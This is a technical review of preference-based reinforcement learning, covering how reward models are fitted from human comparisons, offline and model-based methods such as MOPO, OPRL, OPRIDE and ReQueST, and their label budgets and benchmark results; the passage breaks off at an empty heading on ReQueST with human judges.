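# Learning human preferences from few labels with offline model-based reinforcement learning and meta-learning

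## Learning a reward from a small number of comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a way of teaching an AI system a task by asking people which of two behaviours is better. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from numerical rewards. At each time step it observes a *state*, chooses an *action*, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The state might be a robot's sensor readings and the action a motor command, or the state might be a patient's vital signs and the action a treatment (Steier, 2025, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*). The system chooses its actions by a rule called the *policy*, and training changes the policy to make the total reward as large as possible.

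Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but for many tasks nobody can write one down. Even a formula that looks right may reward the wrong behavior. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated two-legged walker on a standard benchmark's hand-written reward, and it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. When they instead learned the reward from 200 comparisons by a human trainer, the walker used both legs.

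People can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither program nor demonstrate, and they find it easier to compare two behaviours consistently than to grade each on a scale. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave this ease of comparison as their main reason for asking for comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. But each comparison takes a person a few seconds, so a method that needs tens of thousands of them for one skill is of little use to someone who wants to teach a robot in an afternoon.

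### From a comparison to a score

A *segment* is a short stretch of consecutive states and actions, and a *comparison*, or preference label, is a judgement that one segment is better than another. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the segments were video clips of one to two seconds. The rater could pick the better clip, call the two equal, or declare them incomparable, which removed the pair from the data. Raters could have judged single frames faster, but would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results on the robot tasks.

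The *reward model* is a function, usually a neural network, that gives a number to each state and action. The score R of a segment is the sum of those numbers along it. To get from scores to choices, nearly all of this work uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one option a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

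If the first segment scores 3 and the second 2, the chance of preferring the first is 73%. With scores of 5 and 2 it is 95%, and with equal scores it is 50%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Training fits the reward model by lowering the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's answer. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person prefers the segment with score 3, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if they prefer the other one. Each label pushes the two scores apart or together with a strength equal to one minus the probability of the given answer. That strength is 0.27 for the more likely answer here, 0.73 for the less likely one, and almost zero for any answer the model already predicts with near certainty.

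Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so scores of 103 and 102 fit a label exactly as well as 3 and 2, and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Each score is a sum over the whole segment, so a label doesn't show which moment made the rater prefer it. Raters also make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps the loss from any one mistaken click at about 3.0, however far apart the two scores are.

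### What a few labels leave open

Suppose a robot carries cups of coffee to a table, and a reward model gives it *a* points for being fast and *b* points for not spilling. A fast, clean delivery scores *a + b*, and a slow delivery that spills scores 0. If every comparison is between these two kinds of delivery, the loss depends only on *a + b*. A model that rewards only speed (*a* = 4, *b* = 0), one that rewards only not spilling (*a* = 0, *b* = 4), and one that rewards both equally (*a* = *b* = 2) all predict the person's answer with 98% probability, so they have the same loss however many comparisons are labeled. But the first model scores a fast delivery that spills above a slow, clean one, the second scores it below, and the third scores them equally.

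The choice of pairs to compare can matter far more than their number. One comparison of a fast delivery that spills with a slow delivery that does not is enough to separate "be fast" from "do not spill". The difference in scores is now *a − b*. The person picks the fast delivery with 98% probability under "be fast" and 2% under "do not spill", so a single answer shifts the odds between the two readings by a factor of about 55, or about 14 after allowing for the 10% of answers that are random.

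*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in simulated robots despite plentiful labels. The study used 52,326 comparisons, all from a *synthetic labeller*, a program that answers from a known reward function or by imitating a person. In the Reacher task, a robot arm has to bring its tip to a target. The reward model predicted 96.6% of held-out comparisons correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded in only 10.0% of trials, compared with 82.7% for a policy trained on the true reward. The arm folded up and spun. In a feeding task, most recorded attempts approached the patient's mouth from the front, and the reward model learned to use the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance, so it scored a spoon behind the patient's head higher than one at the mouth.

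The optimiser found a policy that scored highly on the learned reward, so bad optimisation does not explain these results. On Reacher, the learned reward gave the spinning policy 45.0 and the good one 3.4, while the true reward gave them −42.7 and −5.6. Held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem because the held-out pairs came from the same kind of recordings as the training pairs and had the same gaps. Part of the problem was that the inputs included joint angles and speeds that have no bearing on the true reward. Performance improved drastically once Tien and colleagues removed such features, but they could tell which ones to remove only because they knew the true reward, which someone teaching a new task usually does not.

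Choosing comparisons carefully helps, though how much is less certain. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses small grid worlds with planted coincidences. In some, the system carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. Good runs go to the goal and stop there, so calm water coincides with success, although standing still anywhere would calm it. The paper's method, IMPEC, picks the run whose rank should reveal most about the reward and uses comparisons to place it in a ranked list. Its position then shows how it compares with every other run in the list, without further questions. In a grid world with lava, IMPEC achieved a mean return of 17.65, against 8.70 for ordinary preference learning with the same number of comparisons. It did better mostly because fewer repetitions of the experiment ended with a reward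 model that relied on the planted coincidence.

These results are encouraging, but Chen and colleagues ran only five repetitions per task and describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. They also kept the noise in the answers low, which favours a method that infers many relations from each answer. Choosing pairs by expected information alone, without the ordered list, was often no better than the ordinary method.

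### Label budgets since 2017

Christiano and colleagues extended earlier work on learning from comparisons to deep neural networks, and later systems use variations of their method. The policy acts in the environment and learns to raise its score under the reward model. Meanwhile, the program picks pairs of segments from this new behaviour for a person to compare, and refits the reward model to all the answers so far.

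The program picks pairs by *ensemble disagreement*, the spread of predictions among several separately trained models. Three reward models predict the person's answer for ten times as many pairs as the person will see, and the person sees only the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If all three predictions agree, the person's answer is likely to add little. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks the method did worse than picking pairs at random.

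Four years later, PEBBLE needed fewer labels. Before collecting any, it explores for 10,000 steps with a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so that the first clips show behavior worth judging. Whenever new labels change the reward model, it recomputes the rewards of all stored experience so that old experience stays usable. With 1,400 synthetic labels on simulated walking and running, PEBBLE matched a policy trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues' reimplementation of the 2017 method, given 2,100 labels, fell short of its own counterpart trained on the true reward.

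| Work and task | Who answered | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, eight simulated robot tasks | people, mostly contractors | 700 per task |
| Christiano and colleagues, seven Atari games | people | 5,500 per game |
| Christiano and colleagues, backflip by a one-legged robot | the researchers | 900 |
| Lee and colleagues, walking and running | program | 400 to 1,400 |
| Lee and colleagues, four robot-arm tasks | program | 2,500 to 10,000 |
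| Lee and colleagues, sweeping an object into a hole, opening a drawer | program | 25,000 to 50,000 |
| Lee and colleagues, backflip by a one-legged robot | the researchers | 50 |
| Lee and colleagues, four-legged robot waves a leg | the researchers | 200 |

The budgets for the robot arm are far larger than a person would tolerate, though they are the amounts Lee and colleagues allowed and may exceed the minimum needed. Contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds per question, so 25,000 answers for one skill would take 21 to 35 hours without a break. These tasks need so many answers partly because they come in stages, and nobody can judge where the arm puts a block until it has learned to grasp one. The drop from 900 to 50 answers for the backflip is impressive by contrast, but in both cases the trainers knew the system intimately and the evidence is a video of the result.

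Human labels also differ in usefulness from synthetic labels, which a program generates. On the 2017 robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On Atari games, they often did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. On Qbert, the system trained on human labels never got past the first level. However, people instructed to favour an upright posture taught a four-legged robot better than the program did. All of these human results come from single runs.

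The timing of the labels also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues gathered them all at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. The early clips showed an untrained policy fumbling and gave the reward model no information about the behaviour that came later. On Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

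### Learning from recordings

Christiano and colleagues' system and PEBBLE both learn by acting in an environment where mistakes do no harm. That would be too dangerous with a car in traffic or a patient in intensive care. *Offline reinforcement learning* avoids this danger by learning a policy from recorded behaviour alone. The recordings consist of transitions, each with a state, the action taken there and the state that followed.

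A policy that only repeated the recordings would not improve on them, so the learned policy has to depart from them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, identifies this distributional shift as the field's key challenge. Training favours the action with the highest estimated value, and an estimate can be high because the action is good or because the estimate is wrong. If 100 actions never occur in the recordings, each is really worth 0, and their estimates carry a random error of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average, and the policy will pick that action. A system free to act would try it, get 0 and correct the estimate, but an offline system cannot try it, so the error remains.

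*Coverage* is how well the recorded data include the states and actions that a good policy would encounter. Steier, reviewing guarantees that depend on coverage, notes that when the data do not cover the wanted behaviour at all, no method can reliably improve on the recordings without further assumptions. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two common remedies. One keeps the learned policy close to the recorded one, and the other uses deliberately low estimates of future reward. The first is safe, but seriously restrictive when a person wants behaviour that nobody recorded.

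A *dynamics model*, also known as a world model, is a learned simulator that predicts the next state from the present state and action. A method is *model-based* if it uses such a simulator to plan, to train a policy or to generate behaviour for comparison. The main advantage of a dynamics model for learning from preferences is that it can be trained without a reward. Every recorded transition shows what an action led to, even if nobody has judged the outcome, and recordings are often plentiful where judgements are scarce. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses two separate datasets, one of trajectories for learning the dynamics and one of comparisons for learning the reward.

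Simulators have errors too, and a policy trained inside one will drift towards the places where the errors are in its favour. The usual defence is *pessimism*, which lowers the estimated value of behaviour about which the data say little. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a multiple of the simulator's uncertainty from the estimated reward at every step:

penalised reward = estimated reward − λ × uncertainty

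With λ = 1, an unrecorded shortcut with an estimated reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4 scores 6, slightly less than the 6.5 for a familiar route with a reward of 7 and an uncertainty of 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the shortcut scores higher, at 8 compared with 6.75. λ therefore determines how much risk is worth taking for a better result.

The justification compares the reward that a policy collects in the simulator with the reward it would collect in reality. Yu and colleagues show that the gap depends on the difference in value between the predicted and real next states, added up along the simulated path. If the uncertainty term is at least as large as the simulator's error everywhere, and λ reflects the range of possible values, the penalties cover the whole gap. The penalised total is then a lower bound on the real one, and a policy cannot raise this bound by exploiting the simulator's errors.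 The learned policy's real reward is therefore at least that of any rival policy minus twice the penalty the rival would collect. This guarantee is strong when the rival stays where the simulator is accurate, but very weak when it goes far beyond the recordings.

The method depends on the uncertainty term, but a simulator's true error can't be computed without access to the real environment. A common substitute is the disagreement among several dynamics models trained on the same recordings, because the models tend to agree where data are dense and diverge elsewhere. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MOPO-style methods as using this disagreement. In the original MOPO, however, each model in the ensemble predicts a spread for its own output, and Yu and colleagues used the largest of these spreads, acknowledging that the estimator has no theoretical guarantee. They also set λ by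 hand. Later researchers tried other ensemble-based measures within MOPO, according to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024).

In experiments by Yu and colleagues, the penalty helped on some tasks and hurt on another. They took recordings of a simulated cheetah that had learned to run and gave them a new reward for jumping. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new reward and MOPO reached 4,017, while the best offline method without a dynamics model reached 1,070. On a similar task, in which a four-legged robot had to run at an angle to its recorded direction, MOPO reached 2,531, while the algorithm it builds on, which has no penalty, reached 14. But on recordings of a hopping robot that mixed expert and mediocre runs, MOPO scored 24 on a scale where 100 is an expert. The algorithm without the penalty scored 56,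 and plain imitation of the recordings scored 112. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the penalty to train policies for real robots.

MOPO learned from numerical rewards. When the reward is learned from a handful of comparisons, the reward model can also be wrong, and a penalty on the simulator does not correct that error. The coffee robot would still spill, even with a perfect simulator of cups and tables, if its reward model had learned "be fast". Penalising disagreement among several reward models may help, but only if they disagree, and models trained on the same lopsided pairs can all make the same mistake.

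### Earlier tasks and the counting of labels

Recordings show what actions lead to, but not what anyone wants. *Meta-learning* reduces the number of labels needed to learn what a person wants by training on many earlier tasks or people, so that the system can learn a new one from few examples. If nearly all earlier users of the coffee robot disliked spills and differed only in how much they cared about speed, a reward model trained on their comparisons can start by penalizing spills and use the new user's few answers to learn how much speed matters to them. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) applied this idea to robot arms. It trained a reward model on ten earlier tasks with MAML, an algorithm that searches for a starting point from which a few training steps suffice, and then adapted the model to new tasks. The method relies on new tasks resembling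 earlier ones, for example on data about windows and drawers being useful for doors. If a new user's wishes are unlike those of earlier users, the model starts from a misleading default, and a few labels may not be enough to correct it.

Hejna and Sadigh report that their method needs 20 times fewer comparisons than PEBBLE on robot-arm tasks. This figure includes only *target labels*, the comparisons needed for the new task or person, and excludes *source data*, which is everything collected beforehand, such as recordings, earlier tasks and other people's comparisons. A claim to learn from "few labels" usually refers to target labels alone. The factor of 20 therefore compares a method that had already learned ten tasks with PEBBLE, which had no source data.

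Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to get the source data. A hospital that has kept records for years already has the recordings, whereas the maker of a new kind of robot may have to collect them all. Labeling the source comparisons takes almost no human effort if the earlier tasks have known reward functions, because a program can then produce the labels, as Hejna and Sadigh did. Otherwise, the labels have to come from another source, possibly people.

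## Choosing comparisons from recorded behaviour (OPRL)

Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL) needs only recordings of behaviour and a few comparisons. It uses no earlier tasks and no dynamics model, and the system never acts in the environment while it learns. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021) introduced the method, and *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) tested it more fully. The recordings contain no rewards and need not show the task the person wants. They can come from a random policy or from a robot doing something else.

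The clips that people compare come from the recordings, so the program only has to replay them:

1. The program cuts the recorded trajectories into segments and pairs them at random.
2. A person compares a few of these pairs, and the program fits seven reward models to the answers with the Bradley–Terry model. The seven differ only in the random numbers from which their training starts.
3. All seven models predict the answer for many unlabelled pairs. A selection rule picks the pair whose answer should be most useful, and the person compares it.
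4. The program adds the answer to its data, trains the models further and returns to step 3 until the labels run out.
5. The learned reward gives a score to every recorded transition, and an offline algorithm trains a policy on the result.

In the maze experiments, the last step turns about 15 answers into rewards for a million transitions. Shin and colleagues mostly trained the policy with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates the recorded actions but weights each one by exp((G − V)/β). G is the total reward that followed the action in the recording, V is an estimate of the reward that usually follows from that state, and β sets how strongly the policy favours the better actions.

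### Rules for picking a pair

The simplest selection rule scores each pair of segments by how much the ensemble disagrees about it. If a share *p* of the models predicts that the first segment will win, the pair's score is *p*(1 − *p*). A split of four models against three gives 0.245, and a unanimous prediction gives 0.

This rule ignores how confident the predictions are. Suppose half the models give the first segment a 51% chance and the other half give it 49%. The pair gets the highest possible value, 0.25, although every model predicts a near tie. *Information gain* corrects for this by measuring how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward:

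information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the single predictions

Entropy is 1 bit for a 50% chance and 0 when the outcome is certain. For the near tie, both terms are almost exactly 1 bit and the gain is 0.0003 bits. If half the models predict 95% and the other half 5%, the average prediction is still 50%, but each model's prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits.

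Shin and colleagues also tried replacing the seven models with a single network to use less compute. They ran it 30 times with different random parts of its last layer switched off, a technique called *dropout*. With AWR, this method often did worse than picking pairs at random.

### Tasks that need no reward

Before testing the selection rules, Shin and colleagues tested whether the usual benchmarks needed a learned reward. In recordings from D4RL, a widely used collection of simulated robot, maze and traffic tasks, they replaced every reward with zero or with the dataset's average reward. On many tasks this made little difference to the scores. AWR scored 1,152 with the true reward and 1,193 with the constant average on mediocre recordings of a hopping robot, and 468 and 511 on expert recordings of a running cheetah.

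The formula for AWR explains why. If every reward is zero, G and V are both zero and every action gets a weight of exp(0) = 1, so the algorithm imitates the recordings, which works well if they are good. A nonzero constant reward can also carry information about the task. An attempt at hopping ends when the robot falls, so a positive constant adds up to more in recordings where the robot stays upright longer. This may be why AWR scored 130 on random hopping data with the constant average reward but only 29 with zero reward, compared with 123 with the true reward.

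*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that offline algorithms can learn good behaviour even from wrong rewards, such as random numbers or the true reward with its sign reversed. The explanation is that pessimism tends to keep the policy among recorded states whatever the reward. If people have recorded mostly sensible behaviour, staying among those states is sensible too. A coffee robot whose recordings contain no spills might avoid spilling even if its reward model rewarded spills, because the states that follow a spill would be outside the data.

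This is good for safety, but it makes claims of label efficiency hard to interpret. If a policy scores 90 after ten comparisons, the comparisons may have contributed 80 points or none, and the only way to find out is to do a run without labels.

Shin and colleagues therefore kept only tasks on which uninformative rewards did clearly worse than the true reward. For each task, they measured how far the best of three alternatives (zero reward, constant reward and a random policy) fell short of the true reward, then divided that shortfall by the gap between the true reward and the worst alternative. The main comparison used five tasks where this ratio was about 20% or more: two mazes, a cheetah with random recordings, a motorway merge and a kitchen robot.

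The cheetah only just qualified, at 20.0%, and is an odd test of running. Even with the true reward, AWR scored 11, compared with about 4,100 on mediocre recordings, so all the policies in this comparison barely move.

### Scores and label counts

A program answered the comparisons using the true reward. Scores in the table are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and AWR with the true reward gets 100. The column for constant rewards gives the score for the better of the two uninformative rewards, calculated from Shin and colleagues' results. The last three columns give scores for policies trained on labels.

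| Task | Labels | Constant reward | Random pairs | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 10 | 13 | 78 | 94 | 89 |
| Medium maze | 15 | −11 | 72 | 86 | 71 |
| Cheetah, random recordings | 200 | 80 | 96 | 114 | 101 |
| Motorway merge | 10 rounds | −73 | 110 | 89 | 92 |
| Kitchen robot | not stated | 75 | 80 | 105 | 159 |

The maze results are the best evidence for the method. With 10 to 15 labels, the policy's score rose from near that of a random policy to 86 or 94. But labelling randomly chosen pairs was enough for most of this improvement, and choosing pairs by disagreement added about 15 points. On the cheetah, 200 labels raised the score by 16 to 34 points over training with a constant reward.

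Shin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is the best rule and that it beat random pairs on all five tasks, but in their own results random pairs scored highest on the motorway merge. The case for disagreement is also weak because each score is an average of only three runs. When they recalculated the averages to give less weight to outliers, disagreement's advantage on the medium maze shrank from 15 points to less than one, although it overtook information gain on the kitchen task.

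The result also depends on the offline algorithm. When Shin and colleagues replaced AWR with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions, choosing pairs by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random on both mazes. On the medium maze, disagreement scored 33, random pairs 41 and information gain 115. A more accurate reward model also doesn't guarantee a better policy. On the motorway merge, reward models trained on pairs chosen by disagreement predicted 88% of held-out comparisons correctly, compared with 84% for those trained on random pairs, but the random pairs led to the better policy.

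Choosing pairs by the models' disagreement can help only once the models have learned something. On the cheetah task, its advantage over choosing random pairs was largest when training began with 50 random labels. With 25, the models were probably too poor for their disagreement to mean much, and with 100, choosing pairs carefully could add little. The rule therefore helps least when a person is willing to answer only ten questions.

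### New tasks and human answers

Shin and colleagues also built tasks that imitation could not solve. In one, a ball has to reach a goal in the medium maze without entering a forbidden region, and 25 chosen comparisons were enough to train this behaviour. In another, the recordings show a ball moving between random points in an open space, and the person wants it to keep circling anticlockwise. No recording contains a full circle, but many contain part of one. The reward model gives these parts high scores, and the offline algorithm joins them because the end of one is close to the start of another. One of the researchers gave the labels for this task.

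The most precise measurements of the effect come from a task with a pole hinged to a cart. The recordings were 1,000 random runs of 200 time steps each. The pole stood upright and in view for 23 steps per run in the recordings and for 111 under the learned policy. When the goal was to spin the pole anticlockwise, the time it spent doing so rose from 72 steps per run to 190.

Six volunteers then supplied the comparisons for the medium maze and the anticlockwise circle. Retraining seven models between questions would have kept them waiting too long, so each volunteer compared 100 random pairs in advance and the program selected 15 of the answers. All six successfully taught the circle. In the maze, the policies averaged 120 with 15 random answers and 117 with 15 chosen by disagreement (about 83 and 81 on the table's scale), compared with 135 for the true reward.

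Encouragingly, 15 human answers were about as useful as 15 synthetic ones, but choosing pairs by disagreement did not help. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the small pool. When they combined all 600 answers, the two methods performed about equally, at 122.5 for random pairs and 122.6 for disagreement. A larger pool should contain more informative pairs, but this experiment gives little evidence that it does.

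### Asking about what affects the best policy (OPRIDE)

OPRL selects comparisons to make the reward model accurate, but the person wants a good policy. Suppose a coffee robot's recordings include two ways of dropping the cup, and the reward models disagree strongly about which is worse. Selecting by disagreement would choose that pair, but the person's answer would be useless because a good policy does not drop the cup at all. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and instead selects pairs by their effect on value.

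A *value function* estimates the total reward still to come from a given state. OPRIDE fits two reward models to the labels so far and trains a value function for each from the recordings. It then picks the segments A and B that maximise

|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|

If V₁ gives segments A and B values of 10 and 2 while V₂ gives them 3 and 9, A is 8 points ahead under V₁ and 6 points behind under V₂. The difference between the two margins is 14, and the answer will count against one of the value functions. If V₁ gives 10 and 8 while V₂ gives 5 and 3, A is 2 points ahead under both, so the difference is 0. No answer could tell the two functions apart, even though they give each segment different values.

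OPRIDE also protects against *over-optimisation*, in which the policy exploits errors in the learned reward. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies future reward by a discount factor slightly below 1 at each step. OPRIDE uses 0.99, but lowers it to 0.7 for the 30% of transitions on which the value estimates vary most. On those transitions, a next state with an estimated value of 20 contributes 14 instead of 19.8. This is a form of pessimism like MOPO's penalty, but it responds to uncertainty about the reward instead of errors in a simulator.

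Yang and colleagues tested OPRIDE on 24 simulated robot-arm tasks with ten synthetic labels each. Of the 1,000 recordings for each task, 50 came from a competent policy with added noise and 950 from a version that acted at random 80% of the time. OPRIDE did better than OPRL on 21 tasks, equally well on one and worse on two. On the ten tasks in the paper's main comparison, OPRIDE averaged 65 and OPRL 30. On six mazes with a four-legged robot, they averaged 57 and 27.

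The comparison somewhat disadvantages OPRL. Yang and colleagues describe starting each of its seven models with one random pair and then adding three chosen pairs. That makes ten questions only if the models started with different pairs, in which case OPRL chose only three of the ten. A fairer comparison for OPRIDE is with Information Directed Reward Learning, a 2021 method that also selects questions about what matters for the best policy. It averaged 57 on the robot arm and 53 on the mazes, eight and four points behind OPRIDE.

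Ablation experiments show that the way OPRIDE chooses pairs contributes to its improvement. On seven robot-arm tasks, OPRIDE averaged 83. With the same variable discount, the average was 58 for random pairs and 57 for pairs chosen by reward disagreement. Disagreement also did no better than random selection in the OPRL study with human answers. About two thirds of OPRIDE's gain over random pairs came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping.

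The evidence for the variable discount is a little weaker. With random pairs, it averaged 58, compared with 47 for a method that penalises the reward instead. The paper also reports a larger gap between full OPRIDE and a version with penalised rewards, but that version's figures are identical to those for the penalised method with random pairs. The larger gap therefore seems to include the effect of choosing better questions.

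### What ten labels add to none

Yang and colleagues also trained policies on wrong rewards, which lets us examine what the ten labels contributed. The table combines their results for seven tasks.

| Robot-arm task | Zero reward | Reversed reward | OPRL, 10 labels | OPRIDE, 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a coffee cup | 7.6 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 59.4 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 22.6 | 16.4 | 50.3 |
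| Push | 57.5 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 59.1 |
| Push past a wall | 81.9 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 24.9 | 6.8 | 78.5 |
| Average | 36.7 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 60.2 |

OPRL with ten labels did worse than a reward of zero on six of the seven tasks, and on average it did worse than the true reward with its sign reversed. A reward model fitted to so few comparisons can evidently do harm, because it steers the policy away from recorded behaviour that was better than the model scored it. OPRIDE scored 48 points higher than OPRL, but only 24 points higher than a reward of zero. That is still an improvement, particularly on sweeping and on pushing the cup, but on the push task ten labels added less than two points.

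Even this comparison is uncertain. Zero reward scored 57.5 on the push task and 38.1 on hammering, but elsewhere the paper lists plain imitation at only 1.2 and 13.2, although an algorithm of this kind should do little more than imitate the recordings when the reward is zero. If the imitation scores are the right baseline, ten labels contributed nearly 60 points on the push task. Yang and colleagues attribute OPRIDE's advantage over wrong rewards to their harder recordings. Only 5% of these came from the competent policy without the extra random actions, compared with 100% in the survival-instinct experiments.

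More labels helped on some tasks. OPRIDE scored 50 on hammering with 10 labels and 76 with 20, but only 80 with 100. On disassembling, it scored just 38 with 100 labels. With 10 labels, it also scored below 20 on assembling parts, closing a box and pushing an object backwards.

In a test with human labels, 15 experienced players compared clips from five Atari games, each making 50 comparisons per game. OPRIDE scored highest in all five games. In Breakout, it scored 257 and OPRL scored 126. If the researchers pooled the players' answers, they had up to 750 per game, so the test supports using OPRIDE with human labels but not the claim that ten labels are enough.

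Yang and colleagues also prove a bound for a theoretical version of OPRIDE. Without constants, logarithms and the discount factor, the shortfall from the best policy is at most about

√(C/N) + √(d/K)

Here N is the amount of recorded data, C grows as coverage of the best policy gets worse, K is the number of labels, and d measures how varied the possible reward functions are. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the second term, but adding labels doesn't reduce the first. In 2024, Pace and colleagues gave a bound for OPRL and a rival method that collects labels on simulated segments.

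### Keeping questions close to the data

The survival instinct comes from staying near the recordings, and a badly chosen question can weaken it. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhou, Luo and Huang, 2026) studies a different kind of comparison, between a recorded action and the action the current policy would take in the same state. If the policy's action is preferred, training raises its estimated value. When that action is far from anything recorded, raising its value can bring back the errors that pessimism is meant to prevent. The method therefore only uses comparisons whose policy action is scored by a separate network as close enough to the data.

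In experiments, this filter made little difference on walking and running tasks, where the recordings cover most of what matters, but it helped a four-legged robot in mazes. The complete method averaged 76 in those mazes, while CQL, the algorithm it extends, averaged 49 without any questions.

However, Zhou and colleagues used 90,000 comparisons per task, which is too many to count as learning from few labels. A person would need 75 to 125 hours to answer them at the pace of the contractors in the 2017 experiments. The answers instead came from the value function of a stronger policy that had already trained in the environment, and the recordings included the true rewards.

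## Comparing simulated behaviour before it is carried out (ReQueST and MoP-RL)

OPRL and OPRIDE can only collect preferences about behaviour that is already in the recordings. If no recording shows a coffee robot taking a sharp corner with a full cup, the reward model can't learn from comparing recordings how bad the resulting spill would be. A dynamics model can simulate the missing run, so a person can judge it without the robot carrying it out.

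### Asking about invented trajectories (ReQueST)

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method of this kind called ReQueST. Before it asks any questions, it trains a generative model on recorded behaviour. This consists of a model of starting states and a dynamics model, which together give the probability p(τ) of any trajectory τ. ReQueST then searches for the trajectory that maximises

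J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J is an *acquisition function*, an estimate of how useful a person's label for the trajectory would be. The other term is higher for more plausible trajectories, and λ sets how much plausibility counts. Suppose that in one invented trajectory the coffee cup flies to the ceiling, with J = 5 and log p = −20, and in another the robot tilts the cup at a corner, with J = 3 and log p = −2. The flying cup scores higher when λ = 0, by 5 to 3, but the tilted cup scores higher when λ = 0.2, by 2.6 to 1.

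Ideally, J would measure how much the label improves the final policy, but nobody can compute that for a realistic task. Reddy and colleagues use four substitutes and generate one trajectory for each. The examples in the table come from a car-racing game.

| What the search maximises | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among reward models | Get labels that are likely to change the predictions | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
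| Predicted reward | Expose bad behaviour that scores well by mistake | The car follows the road and takes a bend |
| Predicted reward with its sign reversed | Collect examples of unsafe behaviour | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Distance from trajectories already labelled | Widen the range of examples | The car stands still |

The person labels every transition in a trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe, rather than comparing trajectories, and four neural networks learn to predict these labels. Each label is worth a fixed number of points, and the reward is the sum of these points weighted by each label's predicted probability, averaged over the four networks. In one task a good state was worth 1 point, a neutral one 0 and an unsafe one −10, so a state with a 10% chance of being unsafe and a 90% chance of being neutral scored −1.

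Labelling single transitions is laborious. Clips from the racing game were 50 transitions long, so a round of four clips required 200 labels. A comparison takes only one answer for two whole clips. Reddy and colleagues note that their method could in principle use comparisons instead.

After each round, ReQueST retrains the reward model and searches for new trajectories. The clips show the person what the reward model currently scores as good or dangerous, so they can stop when they are satisfied. The system acts only after they stop. It uses *model predictive control*, which means it plans several steps ahead with the dynamics model, carries out the start of the plan and then plans again.

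### What the simulated tests showed

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with synthetic labellers, averaging three runs per result. They compared it with methods in which labellers judged real behaviour in the training environment. The most striking result came from a task where a point on a flat map had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its policy never entered the trap. The other methods recognised none of the unsafe states, and their policies failed 75% of the time.

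The search for high predicted reward also exposed a mistake early in training. The first demonstrations moved up and to the right towards the goal, and the reward model extrapolated from them, predicting even higher reward further in that direction. ReQueST therefore generated queries in the far corner. The labeller marked them as neutral, and later queries moved to the goal.

However, the task strongly favoured ReQueST. Training always began in the corner far from the trap and testing began near it, so methods limited to real behaviour rarely came near the trap before the test. Reddy and colleagues also wrote the dynamics by hand and set λ to 0, which let a query jump from the starting point to anywhere on the map. They describe the task as a sanity check. It shows that it helps to ask about places the system has never visited, but not that a learned simulator would find them. When test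 conditions matched training conditions on this task, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes did worse.

The racing game is a more convincing test because it used a learned simulator and the same conditions for training and testing. ReQueST beat methods that used queries about real driving, which rarely left the road, and also beat queries about random trajectories from the same simulator. Leaving out the queries with low predicted reward reduced performance most. Realism mattered here too, since unconstrained search produced incomprehensible clips even with a high λ. ReQueST worked best when each clip began from a real state and followed the dynamics model's predictions.

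### ReQueST with human judges

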